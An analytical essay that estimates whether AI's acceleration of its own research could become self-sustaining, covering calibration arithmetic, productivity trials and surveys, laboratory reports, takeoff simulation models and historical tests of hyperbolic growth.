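The returns to research measure how much progress extra research effort brings. The strength of the AI loop also depends on how much research effort a more capable model adds, which is the least known number in the calculation. Studies of AI's effect on productivity hardly ever report how much more capable one model was than another, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how large the number would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, and then whether it looks that large.

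### The calibration line by line

They multiply three numbers. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product, which is the loop's strength, is above 1.

1. The return to research, r, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
2. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is about 6.5. This is the slope they get when they fit ECI scores to the logarithm of training compute, so strictly it measures the effect of more compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect.
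3. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is unknown. It has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15.

With capability measured as exp(ECI), an elasticity of 0.15 means each ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

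Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the real figure. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in March 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The loop's strength is then 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, AI would have had to make the staff almost 12 times as productive.

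The staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap used in this calculation is to a different model, Opus 4.8. If the right gap were 12 points, the strength would be 0.75.

The 9% is also an average, and later points may have raised productivity more than earlier ones. If the first 10 points doubled productivity and the last 6 doubled it again, the loop's strength would have risen from 0.45 to 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues think it has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

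Even a loop of strength 0.56 would eventually multiply the growth rate by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, if outside inputs keep growing.

### Changing the assumptions

Here is the same formula with a lower estimate of AI's effect on productivity and a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The numbers are calculations, not published estimates, and all assume that research effort triples every year.

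| Loop strength | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers 4× as productive | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| AI makes researchers 2× as productive | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Given the value of 1.18, we can't rule out a loop above the threshold from the original 0.56 alone. Moving from the lowest value to the highest requires two changes in the evidence, and serious researchers have defended both.

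The estimate of 1.18 is much weaker evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because it combines the tenfold figure with an older estimate of growth in effort. If growth in effort had also sped up, to fivefold a year, the estimate would fall to 0.81.

All four values also ignore compute for experiments, which doesn't grow when people work faster. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as the rough salary figures suggest, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The value of 1.18 then falls to 0.39. Labour would have to account for at least 85% of effort for that value to stay above 1.

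Even if 1.18 were correct, progress would accelerate slowly at first. With β = 0.5, the total elasticity E would be 1.09, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% less time than the one before.

### From code to progress

Figures for how much AI speeds up coding can overstate how much it speeds up research, though people often quote them as if they measured research. Suppose that a researcher spends 40% of the week coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The same week's work now takes 5% + 60% = 65% of a week, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. If labour is a third of research effort, effort rises by about 15%. If λ is 0.6, algorithms would then improve about 9% faster, at least until researchers reorganise their work around the faster coding.

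Ordinary companies also lose some of the gain from AI before the work is finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the gains didn't fully carry through to finished software. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, lines of code rose by 30%, the time to review and merge a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5, and the amount of completed software didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which developers wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software.

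More code can also mean less important code. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the rest of an engineer's job were a strict bottleneck, an engineer who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their code output by coding faster. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken up at least seven eighths of the week. More likely, engineers now write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered with before.

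In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so we should count only what they were worth. Counting the four years as time saved would imply an enormous productivity gain.

### Randomised trials

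Trials are the best protection against wishful thinking because they assign AI use at random. METR (2026) ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

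METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial finished tasks 18% sooner with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4% sooner. Neither result clearly differs from zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust these numbers. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

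This problem gets worse as AI improves, so comparing work with and without AI may soon be impossible. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by comparing two models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

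This is close to what the calibration needs, because it measures the benefit of extra capability. If the task were typical of research, and labour were the only input, a speed-up of 1.8 would meet the 15% threshold as long as the two models were less than about four ECI points apart. But the task isn't typical, because a computer can check at once whether a script runs faster, and AI tends to do best at work that can be checked this way. We would learn much more from a second pilot on a task with slow or ambiguous results than from a larger version of the first.

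### Surveys

Surveys can cover a wider range of work, but people find it hard to judge what they would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. If AI lets someone quickly build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project, the gain in speed is large and the gain in value is small. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded.

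Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

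The same workers estimated that the value gain was 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. If we use these numbers for both ends of the calibration, the loop's strength is only about 0.18. The workers expected the gain to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027, which would be a smaller proportional rise than in the previous year. However, people's forecasts of their own productivity are even weaker evidence than their memories of it.

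The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, who estimated how much more output they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude some of the extra, low-value work. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

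METR has been more critical of Anthropic's surveys. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also found that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

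Researchers can check people's impressions against records of their work with AI. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that Claude Code cut the time they needed for tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR's researcher treats this range as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have the best data and choose what to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is good evidence that engineers have changed how they work, but the share of code doesn't measure how much faster they get results. If AI wrote all of the code and review took up all the time saved, the share would be 100% and the speed-up zero. Anthropic has already found that human review is becoming a bottleneck.

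Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure research more directly. In August 2026, it put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a fast rise. But the index measures who leads the work, and Claude could lead more projects without those projects finishing sooner.

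OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The system is useful, but running more agents therefore requires more human supervision.

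Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research session. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher was about to take a detour. At these moments, its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

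### What agents achieve alone

We can also test what AI agents do without people. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a laboratory couldn't expect to speed up its real training runs by a similar factor.

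In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

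Agents do much worse when nobody supplies a score to aim for. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, handled all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the contrast with the fixed tasks is large, and an estimate based only on automatically scored tests would overstate the loop's strength.

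### Picking the low apples

METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests another way to overestimate the loop. Agents made cheap gains at first, then stalled after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR calls the level of spending at which agents and people achieve the same speed-up the "expenditure horizon". Agents achieve more than people for the same money below this level, and less above it. Cunningham and colleagues find that the result fits Cunningham and Shetty's "apple-picking" model, in which agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find.

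Suppose a tree has 100 apples and an agent can reach 30 of them. Each day it picks a fifth of those still within reach. It gets 6 apples on the first day and about 27 in the first ten days, but only 3 in the next ten. Ten agents would pick the same 30 apples sooner, but they couldn't reach any more. People can climb up and pick the other 70, but slowly.

Anyone who measured the agent on its first day would expect 60 apples after ten days, more than twice what it actually picks. A laboratory that measures productivity just after a new model arrives could overestimate the model's later contribution in the same way. The agents might also take easy improvements that researchers would have found anyway, leaving the researchers with harder ones.

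But the model gives more reason to expect progress from better agents. If the next AI model can reach 50 apples, it brings a new burst of progress. The pace then depends on how much further each new AI model reaches and how often new ones arrive, while extra copies of the same one soon stop helping. Making AI cheaper to run would strengthen the loop mainly by adding copies, so Cunningham and colleagues think this part of the feedback is currently weak. They don't draw the same conclusion about gains in capability.

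### Using spending in place of productivity

An input's share of spending can stand in for its elasticity, so we can estimate AI's contribution without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on research, including $20 million to run AI researchers. Adding 1% more AI researchers costs $200,000, or 0.2% of the budget. Spreading that money proportionally across all inputs would instead add about 0.2% to research effort. If AI gave a better or worse return than this, a sensible laboratory would already have moved money into or out of it. So 1% more AI labour should also add about 0.2% to research effort, which is an elasticity of about 0.2, equal to AI's share of spending.

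To apply this to better models, we need to know how many extra copies of a model a gain in capability is worth. Cunningham and colleagues treat one extra ECI point as equivalent to multiplying the number of copies by e^γ. They put γ (gamma) at 0.15 to 0.3, so each point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is γ times AI's share of spending.

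To reach the threshold of 0.15 with γ = 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers. With γ = 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. If r is 2.1, as the tenfold figure for algorithmic progress implies, the required share falls to 24% with γ = 0.3 and 49% with γ = 0.15.

Nobody outside the companies knows AI's real share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which again suggests a loop below the threshold. But γ comes from work published in 2023 and combines results from two studies that used different tasks and models. Companies may also be slow to adjust their budgets when AI improves quickly, in which case AI's share would understate its value.

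### Data that laboratories could publish

Most of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies or would be fairly easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues give a wish list, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. These would help most with the calibration:

| Data | What it would help to estimate | What outsiders have now |
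|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain estimates |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Growth in effort, and AI's contribution to it | Partial estimates for compute, nothing on AI's share |
| Number of researchers, by role and seniority | Growth in human effort | Total staff numbers |
| Trials that compare models of known capability | The effect of each extra ECI point | METR's pilot |
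| Progress per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How soon agents run out of improvements | The NanoGPT experiment |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to research | Scattered examples |

Chan and colleagues consider staff numbers, the division of compute and the split of spending between labour and capital relatively easy to track. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more work, and randomised trials take much more. I would start with quarterly reports of the share of spending that goes on running AI researchers, because this figure is easy to collect and would show whether AI's contribution is rising.

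To improve surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. It also suggests offering workers money to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of those who accept. People might think harder about what AI is worth to them if they could lose it.

Companies may not want to publish figures that help their competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some of these figures in confidence and release totals for the whole industry. Companies could also give outsiders extensive access to internal evidence, as Anthropic did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as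 before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't yet use it to replace the guesses in the calibration.

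## Simulating the model and stating its uncertainty

To predict how much progress to expect next year, we need to know how fast the technology was improving before automation, how much research effort automation adds, and how far the technology can go, as well as which side of the threshold the loop is on. A simulation uses these numbers to calculate progress in small time steps. Running it many times with different numbers gives a range of outcomes.

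### The procedure

For fully automated research with labour as the only input, the steps are:

1. Set the starting values. Let A be 1 on the day AI takes over the research. Choose the old growth rate g₀, the jump J in research effort on that day, λ and r, then calculate β = λ/r.
2. Update research effort. It is now J × A times what the human researchers supplied.
3. Calculate the new growth rate, g = g₀ × (JA)^λ × A^(−β).
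4. Update A by multiplying it by e^(g × step), where the step is 1/12 of a year for a monthly simulation.
5. Apply the limits. If A has passed its ceiling, set it to the ceiling. If new systems take three months to train, use the value of A from three months ago in step 2.
6. Return to step 2, and repeat until the end date.

The starting values involve some judgement. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, found that the efficiency of training language models had doubled about every eight months, and the cost efficiency of running them about every four months. They used the midpoint, a doubling time of six months, for both, so each quadruples every year.

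### A worked case

Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, so g₀ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Automation then multiplies research effort by 10, while λ is 0.6 and the stock of chips is fixed. Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 10^0.6, or almost four.

With r = 0.7, β is 0.86. A rises to 1.44 by the end of the first month, when the growth rate has fallen by 9%, and to 2.01 by the end of the second.

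We can express the results as years of progress at the old pace by dividing ln A by ln 3. An 81-fold gain, for example, is four years' worth. Solving the equation exactly gives:

| r | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | singularity after 1.65 years | | |

A simulation with monthly steps gives slightly different first-year figures, 2.73 instead of 2.67 for r = 0.7 and 5.8 instead of 6.1 for r = 1.3, because it holds the growth rate constant within each month. The error is much larger near a singularity. With r = 1.3, the monthly program runs past the singularity and gives an A of about 900 million after 20 months, which a modeller could easily mistake for a valid result. Modellers usually guard against this by halving the step and running the program again, since an answer that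 changes a lot isn't reliable.

### A large speed-up without a runaway loop

With r = 0.7, the loop is well below the threshold, but the first year still brings 2.7 years' worth of progress. The growth rate takes about two years and eight months to fall back to its old level, and by then the technology has made almost five years' worth of progress.

*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar result from a technical note on the Alignment Forum. The model produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with r set to 0.7, no growth in compute, and the note's median values for everything else.

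Here is the first year's progress in the worked case for three sizes of initial jump:

| Jump in research effort | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 30 times | 4.1 | 7.7 | singularity after 10 months |

A fading loop with a tenfold jump produces more progress in the first year than an accelerating loop with a threefold jump. Forethought expects companies to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. On that view, even a thirtyfold jump would look low. But the jump should be measured from the research effort just before full automation. If AI tools had already tripled effort by then, and the full effect of automation was tenfold, only a 3.3-fold jump would remain. The first year with r = 0.7 would then bring 1.6 years' worth of progress instead of 2.7.

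These figures also count only algorithmic progress. If training compute used to triple every year as well, algorithms supplied half of the growth in effective compute. With the stock of chips fixed, 2.7 years of algorithmic progress is then only about 1.3 years of overall AI progress. People who quote "years of progress in one year" often don't say whether they mean algorithmic or overall progress, and here the speed-up is large by the first measure but modest by the second.

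But compute would probably keep growing. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would speed up software progress without a software explosion, assuming that compute grows at a constant exponential rate. Forethought credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automation would speed up progress even in this case. One reason is that once the researchers were AI systems, their number and quality would grow faster.

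We can do a simple version by hand. Let s be labour's share of research effort and c the growth rate of compute. After automation, AI labour grows at the rate c + g_A, because it benefits from both extra chips and better algorithms. Compute for experiments grows at the rate c. On the balanced growth path,

g_A = r × [s(c + g_A) + (1 − s)c], so g_A = rc/(1 − rs)

The earlier rough figures were staff growth of 2.5-fold a year, compute growth of 3.3-fold a year, a labour share of one third and an r of 1. With these figures, efficiency triples each year before automation and eventually grows sixfold a year afterwards, which is about 1.6 times as fast on a log scale. If the labour share is one half instead, automation eventually makes progress 2.3 times as fast. Unlike the burst on fixed chips, this speed-up lasts as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate.

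### From one run to many

Nobody knows r, so a single run shows only one possible outcome. The standard method, Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw each uncertain number at random from a distribution, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times.

Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose that r is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. If the other numbers stay as they were in the worked case, we can calculate the results directly:

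- In 42% of runs r is below 1, so growth fades.
- In 69% of runs the first year brings at least three years' worth of progress. These include 11% of all runs in which growth is fading.
- In 39% of runs the first year brings at least ten years' worth.

The last figure, 39%, depends heavily on the ceiling. Tripling every year for ten years is a 59,000-fold improvement. If software can improve only 10,000-fold on a fixed set of chips, no run can produce more than 8.4 years' worth of progress, and the 39% drops to zero. The 69% doesn't change, because three years' worth is only a 27-fold improvement.

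Davidson and Houlden's simulation also varies the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The estimate of the limits is the weakest part of this simulation too. Davidson made it by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In a later discussion, he agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

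The values drawn for a run can also easily contradict each other. For example, if efficiency tripled each year on a balanced growth path, an r of 0.7 implies that effort grew 4.8-fold a year, and an r of 1.3 implies that it grew 2.3-fold. A program that draws r and the two growth rates independently will produce many runs that couldn't have led to the present. The modeller should discard these runs or give them less weight, while allowing that progress may have been off the balanced path.

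### The main simulation models

Several later models build on Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023). It starts with a guess at how much training compute an AI system would need to do all cognitive work, and how much less it would need to do 20% of that work. It then simulates spending, chips and algorithms as AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it. Davidson's median estimate for this transition was about three years.

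Epoch AI's GATE (2025) combines a similar model of AI development with a model of the whole economy. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and research, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more investment. GATE is therefore better suited to questions about economic growth than to those about a single laboratory.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which supports a detailed scenario published in 2025, instead lists a series of capability milestones. The forecasters estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next by improving software without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up research at each milestone. A simulation then fills in the speed-up between milestones.

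For example, suppose that people alone would need four years to cross a gap, and that AI makes research five times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each equal step of progress, the gap takes 4.8 months. If it rises by a constant amount, the gap takes 3.9 months. The choice between these two assumptions changes the answer by about a fifth. The human-only estimate matters far more, because doubling it doubles the time.

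The AI Futures model, from the same group, again models research effort explicitly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces it to a few equations to see which parts matter. In METR's version, automating a fraction f of research tasks turns L units of human labour into L/(1 − f). Automating 90% of tasks therefore multiplies labour by 10, and 99% by 100. At 100% the formula divides by zero, so METR stops each run at 99.9999%, where labour is multiplied by a million.

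| Model | What drives progress | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Spending, chips and algorithms, with gradual automation | Time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive work, median about 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software research by AI on fixed chips | About 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in under a year |
| GATE | Investment across the whole economy | Paths of investment, automation and economic growth |
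| AI 2027's takeoff forecast | Human-only research time, divided by a forecast speed-up | Time between capability milestones |
| AI Futures model | Human and AI labour, plus compute | Dates of milestones up to superintelligence |
| METR's simplified version | Labour, compute and the share of tasks automated | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |

METR found that the AI Futures model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, so we can mostly ignore the more complicated parts when we argue about the results. The finding is weaker evidence that the results are correct, because the simplified model shares the original's central assumptions. METR names two of these as the main uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks.

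### When the structure decides the answer

Some conclusions follow from the form of a model before anyone puts in a number. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a clear case and are open about it. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

(elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute) × (1 + λ/β) × (growth rate of compute)

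If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. (Both paths extrapolate a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since grown faster, so the delays are more informative than the dates.)

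They also tested the model's assumption that the elasticity in the formula is constant. If it is, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models trained with the same algorithms. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

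The model's most important assumption is that compute is the bottleneck to progress. The forecast holds only if this is true, and even a perfect fit wouldn't test it. In this model, AI researchers could become a thousand times as productive without affecting progress, so a software explosion is impossible whatever values λ and β take.

AI 2027's takeoff method instead favours an explosion. As long as the forecast speed-up is above 1, AI can only bring each milestone forward. Diminishing returns enter only through the estimates of how long people alone would need to close each gap, so a forecaster who underestimates the difficulty of the later gaps will get an explosion automatically.

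The sharpest dispute has been about AI 2027's separate timelines model, which forecast when AI would match the best human programmers. In some of its runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected in a 2025 critique that such a curve goes to infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The arithmetic supports this. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. If every doubling took 4.5 months, an AI system that started at one second would be more than four years behind one that started at one hour.

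Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of titotal's criticisms but defended the curve's general shape, mainly by arguing that AGI would have an infinite horizon. That argument doesn't show that the bend has already started or that 10% is the right amount, and those two choices determine the date.

We can see the same problem in the worked case. Suppose that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, with equal weights at the start, and that automation multiplies only the labour. The first year's progress becomes:

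| What research needs | r = 0.7 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Labour and experiments, elasticity of substitution 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Labour and experiments, elasticity of substitution 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Moving down one row changes the result more than moving across any row except the first. With r = 1.3, adding experiments also removes the singularity. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws r thousands of times but always uses the first row would give a wide range of outcomes but still leave out most of the uncertainty.

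### Checks to run before publishing

A simulation started several years in the past can be checked against what has happened since. This tests the parts of the model that applied to human research, such as the returns to effort. It can't test the parts that take effect only after automation, so a model can pass and still be badly wrong about the future.

The next step is to vary one parameter at a time. METR did this by fixing one parameter at a series of values, drawing all the others at random, and recording the median year in which AI automates 99% of the research. Steeper diminishing returns (a higher β) and slower automation delayed that year most, while the other parameters had modest effects. Researchers can use these results to decide what to measure next. But varying one parameter at a time can miss interactions between parameters. In the worked case, raising the jump in effort from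 3 to 10 adds 1.2 years' worth of progress when r is 0.7, but 3.8 years' worth when r is 1.3.

Modellers should also change the functional form, by adding a delay, a lower ceiling or a second scarce input. If the main result holds under only one form, they should say so next to the result.

Finally, the results should include the share of runs in which growth fades, because a median doesn't show it. An average is even less useful, because if even one run in a thousand reaches a singularity, the average level of technology after that date is infinite. Percentiles avoid this problem, and it helps to give separate figures for runs that fade, runs that accelerate until they hit a ceiling, and runs that reach infinity because they have no ceiling.

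### Comparing the models with people's forecasts

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records across many subjects) how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

These forecasts are much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, which applies only once AI has automated AI research. The forecasters also had to judge whether that would happen by 2029. If a threefold acceleration could come only from full automation, and would follow it 60% of the time, the experts' answer would imply a 33% chance of full automation by 2029, and the superforecasters' answer a 13% chance. Either group's forecast is therefore compatible with Davidson and Houlden's model.

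The two groups also answered before METR assessed in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Their answers therefore reflect what informed people expected in 2025, and might be higher today.

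## Testing whether progress is accelerating

Estimating a loop's strength takes data that companies mostly keep private. We could instead check whether progress is speeding up, which seems easier. Researchers have been trying this with population and the economy since 1960, and have drawn badly wrong conclusions.

### Population and the economy

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

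N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is the population, K is a constant and t₀ is the date when the population becomes infinite. The best fit had k = 0.99 and put t₀ in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. (The exact date in the paper's title, Friday 13 November, was mostly a joke.) This curve solves our power-law equation with a total elasticity E of about 2. The idea behind it was also a feedback loop: people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can find better ways to support itself.

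The curve fitted two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The model appears to keep passing tests on new data.

According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), population growth peaked in the early 1960s and has slowed since, so the feedback loop was already breaking down. Yet the population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve for another three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The population fell behind only in about 1993, when the curve required growth of 3% a year and the real rate was about 1.5%. For 2020 the curve gives 27 billion people, but the actual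 population was fewer than 8 billion.

A level can stay close to a curve long after growth has slowed, because it includes all earlier growth. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem in about the mid-1970s, when the curve's growth rate overtook the actual one. A test for acceleration should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels.

The margin of five and a half years was also much too narrow, because it assumed that the equation was right and that only its constants were uncertain. Other constants fit almost as well. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with k = 1.17 and a population that becomes infinite in about 2100. The choice of period matters too. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only in about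 1700.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used a better test. As well as fitting the growth of world population, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with each other, such as those that rising seas cut off after the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger societies should have advanced faster, and they did. The comparison covers only a handful of societies, which differed in more than size, but it tests the mechanism itself, whereas a curve could fit world population for many other reasons.

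*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) adds random shocks to the hyperbolic growth model. A war or a plague lowers output, which lowers later growth. Output therefore reaches infinity at a different time in each run of the model, or not at all. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years and got a median date of 2047 for output reaching infinity. This approach represents the uncertainty better than a single curve with a narrow margin. However, the model treats the shocks in each period as independent of those in the last, while real slowdowns can persist for decades. It also doesn't separate population from output, so it can't represent the fall in birth rates that broke the old feedback loop.

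### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus instead worked out what else should happen in an economy on its way to a singularity. For practical purposes, he counted growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity. He modelled an economy in which computers and software ("information capital") improve quickly. If they can easily replace labour, they take over more and more of production, and growth accelerates.

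| What we should see | What Nordhaus found for the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1) | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes, but slowly |
| The capital stock grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
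| Information capital makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, but slowly |
| Faulty statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

In the model's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If that share kept rising at its recent pace of about half a percentage point a year, it would reach that level in about 2100. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

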